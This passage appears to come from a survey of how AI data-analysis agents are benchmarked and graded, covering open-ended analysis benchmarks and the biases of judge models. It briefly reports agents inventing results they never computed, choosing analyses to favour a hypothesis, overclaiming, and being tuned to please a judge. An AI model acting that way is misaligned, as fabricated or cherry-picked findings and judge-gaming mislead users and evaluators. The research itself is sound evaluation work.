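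Large files raise costs and create new ways to fail. Volumes in the federal archive run to about 1,000 pages, and 582 of the 1,435 files exceed the 5 MB limit of Dropbox's tool for fetching file contents. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of time on more than a quarter of its attempts. On OfficeQA Pro V2, Claude Fable 5 in its standard harness got stuck parsing document after document and cost $37.36 per question on average, compared with less than a dollar per task for the most expensive model in DABstep's launch tests. Genie cut the $37.36 to about a ninth, not counting the initial parsing of the archive.

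Licences limit which documents a benchmark designer can use. Snowflake and its partners publish MADQA's questions for noncommercial use, along with an index of documents that other organizations own and host. If a host removes a file, the questions about it can no longer be answered. Treasury records largely avoid this problem, but a benchmark built on card networks' handbooks would probably need the networks' permission. DABstep's designers could avoid needing permission by laying out their own manual and fee rules as a PDF.

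It can also be hard to tell whether the parser or the model caused a wrong answer. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran the same questions on PDFs and on parsed text, which separates the two causes on average but doesn't explain an individual failure. Tambi and colleagues tried to anticipate failures by listing 303 plausible wrong answers, such as the total with a misread digit or the figure from a neighbouring row, but agents gave only 20 of them. Of the 38 wrong numbers that at least four agents gave, 29 were not on the lists, so somebody had to trace those errors from the agents' records and the scanned pages.

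## Open-ended analysis: findings, narrative and recommendations

Benchmarks such as OfficeQA Pro and MADQA put scans and printed tables back in the input, but analysts more often produce a note to a manager, a report or a presentation than a short answer.

### Three products of an analysis

A finding is a claim that the data supports, such as "our payment fees rose by €4,400 in March, about half of it because we sold more." A narrative is a set of findings that an analyst has selected, ordered and explained for a particular reader. A recommendation proposes an action based on findings, but it also requires a goal, the costs of the options and a view of how much risk to accept.

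A factoid question makes many of the decisions behind these products before the agent starts work.

| Product | What the question decides for the agent |
|---|---|
| Finding | What to ask, which variables and method to use, how sure to be |
| Narrative | Which results matter to the reader, how to order them, when to stop looking |
| Recommendation | Which options to compare, what counts as success, how much risk to take |

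An agent told to round to two decimals, for example, can't reply with a range or report that the data can't answer the question. It also has a clear stopping point, because the task is finished once it has the number.

The €4,400 comes from an invented case that shows why the choice of method matters. A merchant sold €1,000,000 in February and paid fees of 1.0% on average, or €10,000. In March it sold €1,200,000, its customers used costlier cards, and it paid 1.2%, or €14,400. To divide the increase between the two causes, an analyst can change the sales first and then the fee, or the other way round:

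| Order | Due to higher sales | Due to costlier cards |
|---|---|---|
| Sales first | €200,000 × 1.0% = €2,000 | €1,200,000 × 0.2% = €2,400 |
| Cards first | €200,000 × 1.2% = €2,400 | €1,000,000 × 0.2% = €2,000 |

Both rows add up to €4,400, but the main cause differs between them. A benchmark designer could specify the order to get a single gold answer. It would be more useful to tell the manager that the two causes contributed about equally, which is true whichever order the analyst chooses.

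### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Analysing real data involves many more choices than this. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team got the same data on 2,053 players and the referees they had played under during their careers. Of the 61 analysts, 38 had doctorates, and the teams commented on each other's methods before settling on their own.

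The organizers expressed every result as an odds ratio. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant relationship and nine did not. Five of the 29 results show the spread:

| Statistical model | Control variables | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
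|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 2 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 2 | 0.96 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| Mixed-model logistic regression | 2 | 1.31 | 1.10 to 1.56 |
| Mixed-effects model with a logit link | 2 | 1.48 | 1.20 to 1.84 |
| Poisson regression | 1 | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 |

The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The highest estimate is too imprecise to rule out much, and 22 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.10 and 1.48. But a grading program with the median as its gold answer and a tolerance of 0.01 would pass at most four teams. If the gold answer were "yes, there is a significant relationship", the program would fail nine teams.

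Much of the teams' freedom was in choosing control variables, the other characteristics whose influence an analyst tries to remove. The teams used 21 different combinations. Some included a player's club and league, and one team leader found that including them might explain why several teams had no significant result. The data recorded only each player's club and league at the time of collection, but many players had moved during their careers, so the teams argued about whether to include these variables.

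Skill doesn't account for the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues found a similar spread among the teams with the most statistical expertise and among the rest. Teams whose methods their peers rated highly had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the others.

A defender of factoid questions could fairly reply that the question was ambiguous. "More likely" might refer to the raw difference between the two groups or to the difference that remains after adjusting for factors such as a player's position, and the two need different analyses. A more precise question would surely have brought some of the teams' results closer together.

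Two later studies suggest it wouldn't have been enough. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) drew a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each, so its results don't depend on a single loosely worded question about football. Nearly 500 analysts took part and often reached different conclusions, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

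To address the wording, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told AI agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran the agents almost 5,000 times on three data sets, including the red-card data, and the agents still disagreed. On a data set about television news and political views, even analyses that passed a check for soundness differed on the direction of the effect.

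When the researchers also gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams, the estimates clustered around that team's result. So a question of this kind has one answer only if it specifies most of the method as well as the quantity, as the questions in InfiAgent-DABench do.

### Many right answers, and many wrong ones

It doesn't follow that open-ended work is a matter of taste. In the fee example, €2,000 and €2,400 are both defensible figures for the effect of higher sales, but €3,500 is wrong whichever order the analyst uses. Bertran and colleagues had a second model read the complete record of each run, and it rejected about a third of them. A competent reader would reject a report for any of these faults:

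- **Invented results.** In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had never computed. Others recalled the published red-card findings from their training and didn't analyze the file.
- **The wrong quantity.** An agent might give an odds ratio, for instance, when the task asked for a difference in probability.
- **No measure of uncertainty.** The reader can't tell whether an estimate of 1.31 rules out 1.
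- **Misread output.** Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, found cases where a model took a falling trend for a rising one.
- **A cause the data can't show.** The red-card data can't separate referees' bias from differences in how players behave. At the end of that project, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its mechanism unknown.

When an agent picks analyses that favour a hypothesis, the fault is harder to see in a finished report. Bertran and colleagues gave agents sceptical, neutral or eager instructions, and the eager ones told agents to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most eager instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the data set. The auditing model rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under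 neutral instructions and 48% under the most eager ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in declared support but didn't close it.

Each analysis the agent keeps might look reasonable on its own, even if the agent chose it for its result. A grader who sees only the report is unlikely to notice this.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent needs such a strong push. Bertran and colleagues found only modest effects from describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing prior beliefs in four fields, from political science to biology, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Agents can also disagree without any push. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), repeated runs of one analysis differed even under identical settings, though that experiment covered a single task and did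 not let the models revise their code.

### Grading the decisions instead of the answer

If several results are defensible, a benchmark can check whether the choices that led to the agent's result were defensible. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark built on this idea, uses 12 research questions and their data sets, including those from the red-card study.

Eleven experts analyzed the data independently and recorded their decisions. GPT-4 suggested further options, and the experts judged both its proposals and each other's. Their agreement rate was 75% to 80% on decisions by other experts but only 13% to 27% on GPT-4's. The finished key has 536 justified decisions of three kinds:

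1. Which concepts matter. In the red-card study, a player's physical presence might influence the referee.
2. How to measure them. Body mass index, computed from height and weight, could stand in for physical presence.
3. Which statistical model to use, and with which variables.

In BLADE, an agent submits a full analysis, and a program uses a language model to help match the agent's decisions to the answer key, so the agent can get credit for any approach the experts accepted. BLADE also has 188 multiple-choice questions about which decision is most or least justifiable.

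The best models of 2024 did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions but poorly on the full analyses, where the highest overall score was 44.8 out of 100. Their analyses were usually basic and varied little. Over ten attempts, every model working in a single turn matched less than 27% of the experts' ways of measuring concepts and less than 13% of their statistical models. Models that could explore the data step by step generally covered more. GPT-4o produced a working, non-empty analysis 96% of the time, but code that ran did not guarantee a sensible analysis.

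The low coverage is less worrying than the finding that fewer than 35% of the models' choices of statistical model and variables matched anything the experts had accepted. A manager with one question needs only one sound analysis, so an agent that produced the same sound analysis ten times would serve her well while covering very little of the answer key.

Even that figure depends on the key being close to complete. In an experiment reported in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from AI agents' analyses fell outside a fixed list of analytic choices. At least one decision missing from the list changed a conclusion. Under BLADE, an agent would lose credit for a good idea that none of the 11 experts had thought of or accepted.

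BLADE lets the agent choose the variables and method, but it still fixes the research question and doesn't grade how the agent interprets its results. An agent could therefore choose an excellent model and misread its output without losing points.

### Hiding findings for the agent to discover

*InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024) goes further by letting the agent choose its own questions. It has 475 findings planted in 100 business data sets of 500 rows each. In one data set, the time needed to resolve a technical problem grows steadily over the year. The designers know this trend is there because they wrote the formula that produced it.

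The agent gets a table and a goal, such as analyzing why incidents are unevenly distributed across categories. It has to decide what to look into, run the analysis and write a summary. Experts prepared a reference notebook for every data set that ends with recommended actions. A judge model compares the agent's findings and summary with those in the notebook.

Sahu and colleagues' own agent, running on GPT-4o, scored 0.60 out of 1 for its individual findings when given a specific goal. When they replaced that goal with "I want to find interesting trends in this dataset", the score fell to 0.40. The data and planted findings were the same, so a third of the score depended on telling the agent roughly where to look. A factoid question gives much more help, because it also names the quantity to find.

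Agents scored highest on describing what had happened, followed by explaining why, recommending actions and, last, making predictions. The models are old, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but the effect of the goal is directly relevant to what a benchmark misses when it asks only precise questions.

Planting findings lets a benchmark's designers know what is true, but it makes the data somewhat less realistic. Random sampling filled many of the other columns, so an agent doesn't face the dozens of real but unimportant patterns in a company's records and has less need to judge which patterns matter. The judge model scores only the agent's best match to each planted finding, so false claims elsewhere in the list don't lower the score for individual findings. The designers' agent produced 15 findings per data set, about three times the average number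 planted.

They did test for false discoveries in one data set by weakening or reversing the planted trend. No model reported a rising trend when there was none, which is reassuring, but the models also missed the trend when it was slight.

### A database and no question

Liu and colleagues argue that a search for planted anomalies is closer to information retrieval than to open-ended analysis. They distinguish executional intelligence, the ability to carry out a given task, from investigatory intelligence, the ability to decide what is worth investigating. On their project page, they point out that an agent has to choose what to investigate before it can work out how.

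The benchmark DDR-Bench gives the agent a database, tools for running SQL and Python, and an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048," with no question or stated goal. The agent decides when it has seen enough, then writes a report. It does this for 291 cases from three sources: 100 hospital patients, 91 people who wore activity trackers, and 100 American companies with their financial statements.

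The designers grade the reports against text that the agent never sees. A hospital patient's record includes tables of tests and drugs, and doctors' notes. The agent gets the tables, while GPT-5 mini turns the notes into a checklist of facts. Company filings are split the same way, and for the activity trackers the facts come from surveys of the wearers' wellbeing. More than 50 experts checked that an agent could reasonably infer each fact from the data it had. The resulting checklist has 2,058 items, and the designers use GPT-5 mini to count how many of them each agent's findings support.

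Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with an average of 47.7%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 38.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 37.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but one comparison should age well because it holds the model fixed. Liu and colleagues turned every checklist item into an explicit question and put these questions to Qwen3-Next, a smaller open model:

| Items correct | Patients | Companies | Activity trackers |
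|---|---|---|---|
| No question, notes made along the way | 16.80% | 45.58% | 35.40% |
| No question, final report | 20.80% | 31.10% | 32.87% |
| Each item asked as a question | 27.13% | 70.55% | 31.95% |

On the company data, telling the agent what to look for added 25 points to the score for the notes and 39 to that for the final report. A factoid benchmark would have recorded only the 70.55%. However, some of the gain reflects the checklist more than the agent's judgment. A question reveals which facts are on the checklist, and a sensible agent might leave some of them out of a report as too obvious to mention, such as the patient's sex, which one sample item asks for.

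We can learn much less from the activity-tracker results. Those items have three possible answers (better, worse or the same), so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. Qwen3-Next did no better than that in two of the three rows, and the best score by any model was below 42%. Whatever the experts thought, step counts and sleep records may not reveal much about whether somebody's mood has improved.

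DDR-Bench also gives a rare measurement of the step from findings to narrative, because it scores both the notes an agent makes as it works and its final report. These are the scores on the company data:

| Model | Notes | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 77.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.1% | 44.3% |

Claude and DeepSeek left out many facts they had already found. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, possibly because it drew conclusions from the whole investigation that no single step had supported. But a narrative is supposed to leave some facts out, and a checklist score doesn't show whether an agent overlooked a fact or left it out as unimportant to the reader.

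Liu and colleagues examined 206 failures by hand and traced 58% to insufficient exploration. The agent looked at too few tables, often because it stopped too early, or found the right data but didn't pursue it. Stronger models were more prone to a different error, claiming more than the data supported. A factoid question would prevent many of the exploration failures, because the agent would know it hadn't yet found the answer.

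Checklist grading also gives no credit for discoveries that the checklist's designers didn't anticipate. To see how much this matters, the researchers took the findings that matched no checklist item and had GPT-5 mini judge which of two models' findings were more useful. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by checklist score, which suggests that the checklist doesn't systematically favor the wrong models. However, the two rankings aren't fully independent, because GPT-5 mini had also written the checklist and graded the reports.

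### Whether recommendations belong in a test

None of these benchmarks does much to evaluate recommendations. BLADE and DDR-Bench don't require them, and InsightBench compares an agent's advice with an expert's, so a different but equally good proposal may lose points. Some would say that an ability test should cover only facts, because the right recommendation depends on what the company wants, and marking one as correct means grading the agent on its agreement with the benchmark designers' values.

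The objection holds for the choice of goal, but a recommendation also contains claims that a grader can check. Suppose the merchant from the fee example considers steering customers towards cheaper cards, and the agent estimates that this would cut the average fee from 1.2% to 1.1% and drive away 2% of sales. On March's figures, the merchant would save €1,464 as fees fell from €14,400 to €12,936, but it would lose €24,000 in sales. The plan is worthwhile only if the merchant's margin on those sales, before payment fees, is below about 6.1%. At a 10% margin it would lose €2,400 in profit, which is more than it saves in fees, while at 5% it would lose €1,200.

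An agent that doesn't know the margin can still soundly advise the merchant to steer customers if the margin is below 6.1% and otherwise change nothing. A grader can check the arithmetic, whether the report gives a source for the 2%, and whether the advice follows. If the report puts the margin at 10% and recommends steering to raise profit, it contradicts itself, whatever the merchant's goals are.

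The merchant might steer customers for another reason, such as reducing its dependence on one card network, and accept the €936 cost. A grader should not mark that goal wrong, but it can require the agent to state the goal and report the cost.

A grader can check a recommendation's factual support in the same way. Suppose an agent read the red-card data and advised a league to retrain its referees because they were biased. The data can't establish that bias is the cause, so a grader could reject the reasoning without taking any position on how much a league should spend on fairness. Advice to collect data on how players behave before deciding would pass.

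## Grading reports with rubrics, judge models and human experts

Reports and recommendations are prose, which a program can't usefully compare with a gold answer. Most designers therefore use a judge model, but they vary in how much discretion they give it. Some use it only to check whether a report contains a particular fact, while others use it to decide which of two reports is better.

### Matching claims against a reference

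*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for data agents at Adobe. A judge model splits the agent's reply into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check as true or false. It splits the reference answer in the same way, keeping only the claims relevant to the question. It then pairs matching claims one to one and gives no partial credit.

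Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of claims in the reply, so it falls when the agent makes things up. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of claims in the reference, so it falls when the agent leaves things out. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct claims in the two texts combined.

Suppose the merchant whose fees rose from €10,000 to €14,400 asks an agent why:

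| Claim | In the reference | In the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Fees rose by €4,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Sales rose by 20% | Yes | Yes |
| The average fee rose from 1.0% to 1.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Sales and costlier cards contributed about equally | Yes | No |
| Costlier cards were the main cause | No | Yes |
| Fraud attempts also rose in March | No | Yes |

The report makes five claims, the reference has four, and three match. Precision is 3/5 = 60%, recall is 3/4 = 75%, and accuracy is 3/(5 + 4 − 3) = 50%.

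The two unmatched claims in the report lower its precision equally, even though the one about the main cause contradicts the reference and the one about fraud may be true and useful. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of company research tasks from ServiceNow, avoids this problem by measuring only recall. Its designers plant facts in emails, slides and spreadsheets, and a judge model counts how many of them the agent reports. The judge ignores unmatched claims because the usefulness of an extra finding is subjective.

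An agent could then get full recall by copying out every file. To prevent this, the judge reads at most five more claims than the reference contains, so it would read up to nine in the fee example. The designers also plant irrelevant facts and measure how well the agent avoids repeating them. They acknowledge that the cut-off limits how much credit an agent can get for unexpected discoveries. DDR-Bench's checklist also measures recall and has a similar limit.

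Results from *DRBench* suggest that a judge needs the list of planted facts, because it can hardly notice what a report has left out if it doesn't know what the files contain. The judge also rated each report for general quality, including completeness. When the designers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in their agent, the share of planted facts it found rose from 13.2% to 36.5%, but its quality rating rose only from 88.2 to 93.4.

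Research on the open web has no such list, but a judge can still check whether a report's sources support its claims. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a judge model extract each statement along with the web page it cites and decide whether the page supports it. On their 100 research tasks, Gemini's Deep Research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, and 81% of its citations supported the statements they were attached to. Perplexity's agent averaged 31 supported citations per report, with 90% of its citations supporting their statements. *DR. BENCH* (2025), another benchmark, points out that this check ignores whether the cited source is credible.

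### Weighted rubrics

A rubric can also reward qualities that aren't claims, such as a clear structure, and subtract points for faults. *DRACO* (2026) uses such rubrics to grade reports on 100 research tasks adapted from real requests to Perplexity's research agent. A judge model checks whether the report meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights, and a negative result counts as zero.

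An invented rubric for the fee report might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that fees rose by €4,400 | +10 | Met | 10 |
| Explains how it divided the rise between the causes | +6 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives a source for its estimate of lost sales | +4 | Met | 4 |
| Blames fraud for the rise without evidence | −5 | Met | −5 |

The report gets 9 of 20 possible points, or 45%. Without the penalty it would get 70%.

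The weights depend on what the designers value. In *DRACO*, penalties outside medicine typically range from −10 to −25, but dangerous medical advice can lose a report 500 points, which would usually cancel all the points it earned elsewhere. A task has 39 criteria on average, and about half of them check facts.

Experts write DRACO's rubrics with help from a language model. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge model writes the criteria and weights for each task, under headings such as depth and readability. *DR. BENCH* criticizes such criteria as generic and has experts write at least eight for each of its own tasks. In Du and colleagues' tests, the judge agreed with experts on 71.3% of comparisons between reports when it used tailored criteria and on 68.3% when it used the same criteria for every task, which suggests that tailoring the criteria helps somewhat. Dropping the weights lowered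 agreement by only 0.2 points.

Rubric benchmarks also narrow their questions. DRACO used a language model to add details such as the user's profession, the period to cover and the output format. It then kept only tasks for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. These tasks give the agent far more freedom than factoid questions do, but the selection excludes many cases in which competent analysts would disagree.

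### Comparing two reports

Judge models often fail to separate good reports from mediocre ones when they score each report alone. Du and colleagues found that scores were uniformly high, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on research reports, found that scoring reports one at a time often produced ties or the wrong order, even when the reports clearly differed in quality.

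Asking which of two reports is better avoids the problem of the scale but introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever report comes first or last. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped:

| Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins |
| B | B | B wins |
| A | B | Tie, because the judge chose the first report both times |
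| B | A | Tie, because the judge chose the last report both times |

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this bias by swapping the order of the answers in deliberately tricky pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, changed 14.7%.

Comparing two reports doesn't show whether either is any good, and comparing every pair takes a lot of work. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a judge would need 90 readings per task to see each pair in both orders. Du and colleagues instead compare every report with one fixed reference report. The judge scores both reports on the same criteria, and the final score is the agent's share of the total. If the agent's report gets 8 and the reference gets 7, the agent's score is 8/(8 + 7), or about 53%. A report as good as the reference would score 50%.

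The reference reports came from Gemini's research agent in April 2025, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used them in September 2026. Reusing old references keeps scores comparable over time, although *DR. BENCH* argues that a fixed report can't adapt to changing expectations.

### How DAComp combines a rubric with comparisons

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) grades reports on 100 open-ended data-analysis tasks using a rubric and comparisons with five baseline reports. The rubric covers completeness, accuracy and insight, and has a weight of 0.6. The comparisons cover readability, analytical depth and charts, and have a weight of 0.4.

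The rubric allows for several correct methods. Experts list the sound ways to approach each part of a task, and each approach has its own criteria, often with expected numbers. The judge picks the approach that best fits the report and applies only those criteria. For the fee example, such a rubric could accept either €2,000 or €2,400 as the effect of higher sales, depending on the method the agent used. A task has about 13 approaches and 22 criteria on average. Lei and colleagues checked the lists against answers from five models to make sure the lists included every strategy the models used.

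In the comparisons, the judge decides whether the agent's report is better than each baseline, the same, or worse. The score is the number of "better" verdicts minus the number of "worse" ones, divided by the total, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose a report earns 15 of 20 rubric points and is better than three baselines, the same as one and worse than one:

- Rubric: 15/20 = 0.75
- Comparison: (3 − 1)/5 = 0.40
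- Final score: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.61

A report that matches all five baselines gets zero for the comparison, the same as one that is worse than all of them, and can't score more than 0.6 in total. On this scale, GPT-5.6 Luna's 7.66 for visualization means its charts rarely beat the baselines, not that they were nearly worthless.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks specific to each task with a five-criterion expert rubric and reports one score out of 100.

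### Checking a judge against experts

To validate a judge model, designers have people grade a sample of the same work and measure how often the judge agrees with them. In *DRBench*, people and the judge agreed on 91.3% of 264 decisions about whether an agent's finding matched the reference. That rate is high, but raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

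Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. DRBench reports a kappa of 0.683. It doesn't give the underlying counts, but these invented ones reproduce both of its figures:

| | People: match | People: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: match** | 32 | 11 | 43 |
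| **Judge: no match** | 12 | 209 | 221 |
| **Total** | 44 | 220 | 264 |

The observed agreement is (32 + 209)/264 = 91.3%. The judge finds a match in 43 of the 264 cases and people find one in 44, so by chance both would find a match in 2.7% of cases and neither would in 69.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 72.5%, and κ = (0.913 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725) = 0.68.

A judge that always answered "no match" would agree with people on 83% of these decisions, but its kappa would be zero. Even the judge in the table misses 12 of the 44 matches that people found.

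Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a judge model. The table shows kappas from Lei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Those for DAComp are weighted, so two scores that are close together count as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

| What the graders judged | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| DAComp, rubric criteria | 0.906 | 0.834 |
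| DAComp, charts compared with a baseline | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| DAComp, readability compared with a baseline | 0.601 | 0.604 |
| PandaLM, the better of two answers | 0.920 | 0.753 |
| Judge's Verdict, quality of a technical answer | 0.562 | 0.620 |

The judge agrees with people on readability about as well as they agree with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more human grader, but these figures don't show whether it judges readability well. On PandaLM, people agree closely with each other and the judge agrees with them much less, so the shortfall is due to the judge.

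The experts in *DeepResearch Bench* also disagreed often, which limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. They agreed with each other on 68.4% of comparisons between two reports, where chance would give about 50%. The judge agreed with them slightly more often, on 71.3%, perhaps because its preferences are less idiosyncratic than a single expert's.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's average scores and the experts', but across only four agents. A judge with a plain prompt and no rubric reached 0.989, although it agreed with the experts on just 58.9% of individual comparisons. A judge can rank a few very different agents correctly and still be unreliable on a single report.

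### The case against judge models

DABstep's designers rejected judge models as biased and subjective. Their objection becomes stronger when it is spelled out:

1. Judges favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and the style of their own model family.
2. They overlook wrong numbers.
3. Their standards change with each new version.
4. Developers can tune agents to please them.

If these premises hold, a report's score depends partly on which judge grades it. This concern dates back to the 2023 MT-Bench study, but the models and the ways of using them have changed since then.

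#### Length, position and family

The evidence on answer length depends heavily on the grading method. Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler to test whether this swayed judge models that picked the better of two answers. Their measure of this bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so padding still sways strong judges somewhat.

*DEER* (2025), which grades expert reports on five dimensions, found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 reports. Padding could still affect scores, because longer reports may also differ in content. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam answers, also found no length bias when judges had a detailed rubric. Without one, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. *DeepResearch RewardBench* classified judges' errors on research reports and attributed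 63.5% to judging by features that weren't in the rubric, and only 7.7% to mistaking length or tidy structure for quality.

Using human graders doesn't remove the influence of length. In one set of student essays, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and length, and length influenced the language model's scores less than the human scores.

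Position bias is easy to remedy by swapping the order of the reports. It was also modest in *DeepResearch Bench*, where reversing the order lowered agreement with experts from 71.3% to 69.6%.

Favouritism towards a model's own family is harder to establish. *DRACO* scored the same systems with three judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
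| Perplexity's research agent, running on Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini's research agent | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's research agent, running on o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |

The ranking is stable at the top, but less so further down than its designers suggest. With Gemini as judge, o3 beats Opus 4.5 by five points, and with Sonnet it loses by nine. Sonnet gave the two plain Opus models 10 to 12 points more than Gemini did, while the two judges' scores for the other systems differed by at most five. This could reflect a bias towards Opus in Sonnet's grading, or Gemini may have scored Opus unusually low, since GPT-5.2 also put Opus 4.5 level with o3.

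Other results are evidence against strong favouritism. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded statistical reports it had written, and its scores were slightly lower overall than those of human evaluators. In DAComp, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same rank.

Using several judges is a popular remedy, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time, but only 75% of the time if they all made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that errors were highly correlated across repeated verdicts from one model. Sampling the smallest judge five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families also helped less than it would have if the errors had been independent. The money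 is probably better spent on narrow criteria than on a larger panel.

#### Wrong numbers in good prose

The premise about numerical errors is the best supported. The judge model that Tambi and colleagues tried, for example, was too lenient with figures that were one digit off. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a related weakness: models judging answers about images tend to prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. When the correct answer was the less informative one in half of the cases, their accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

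Tamhane and colleagues tested a judge model that had no reference. On 53 cases, the correlation between its verdicts and those of three experts was −0.379, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the judge tended to disagree with the experts. It had relied on the checks in the agent's own instructions and never examined the data.

To fix this, they store the reference as code. The grader runs a program that computes the expected answer from the current data, and the judge only matches claims against the result. This raised the correlation to 0.427, compared with 0.331 for a reference written in ordinary language. The code also keeps the reference correct when the data changes, so a benchmark needn't freeze its records.

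A correlation of 0.427 is still modest, and the method works only where code can compute the expected answer. Code can confirm that fees rose by €4,400, but not whether the merchant should steer customers towards cheaper cards or whether the report's reasons support that advice. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives its criteria from expert reports, excludes the validity of arguments from its combined score because its general rules for judging them need further validation.

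#### A new judge, a new standard

Companies regularly replace their models, and a benchmark's judge may change with them. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, while *Dr.Credit* (2026) ran the same benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their scores are not strictly comparable. In DRACO's results, switching the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 lowered Perplexity's score by 20 points on the same reports.

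In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed test set, but the difference was unclear on ordinary proposals. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

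The Mistral judge still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each proposal, so someone who read a sample of them would not have noticed the problem. It could also still list defects, and it scored code reviews without this problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. The judge failed at turning an assessment into a number, which is another reason to prefer yes-or-no criteria to a general score.

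Designers can freeze a judge model if they have its weights, but if it runs only on a company's servers, the company may withdraw it. Zhang and Yang propose testing any replacement with about 200 calls on work of known quality. If all the scores have shifted together, the designers can adjust the scale. If the ranking has changed, they need to score everything again, and if the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it.

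#### Writing for the judge

An agent can raise its score by exploiting the rules without doing better work, which is why DRBench's designers considered their cut-off essential. The problem is more serious in training, where *Dr.Credit* and similar methods reward agents for meeting rubric criteria. An agent trained this way may learn both to write better reports and to satisfy a particular judge.

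The evidence for this is weaker than for the problem with numbers. Zhang and Yang put proposals through six rounds of revision against a judge and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge, although they didn't test revision methods that retain information from earlier rounds. Designers can reduce the risk by hiding the rubric, penalizing unsupported claims, and using a different judge for the final test than for training. Grading factoid answers instead doesn't remove the risk, since developers can tune an agent to those too, as MotherDuck did with DABstep.

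### What grading costs

Running a judge is fairly cheap, but writing good criteria is not:

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Matching a DABstep answer by program | Practically nothing |
| Judging a report in *DeepResearch Bench* | $0.13 with the chosen judge, $0.04 to $0.47 with others |
| Grading a reply against Tamhane and colleagues' code | About 24,600 tokens |
| The same, with a reference in ordinary language | About 29,200 tokens |
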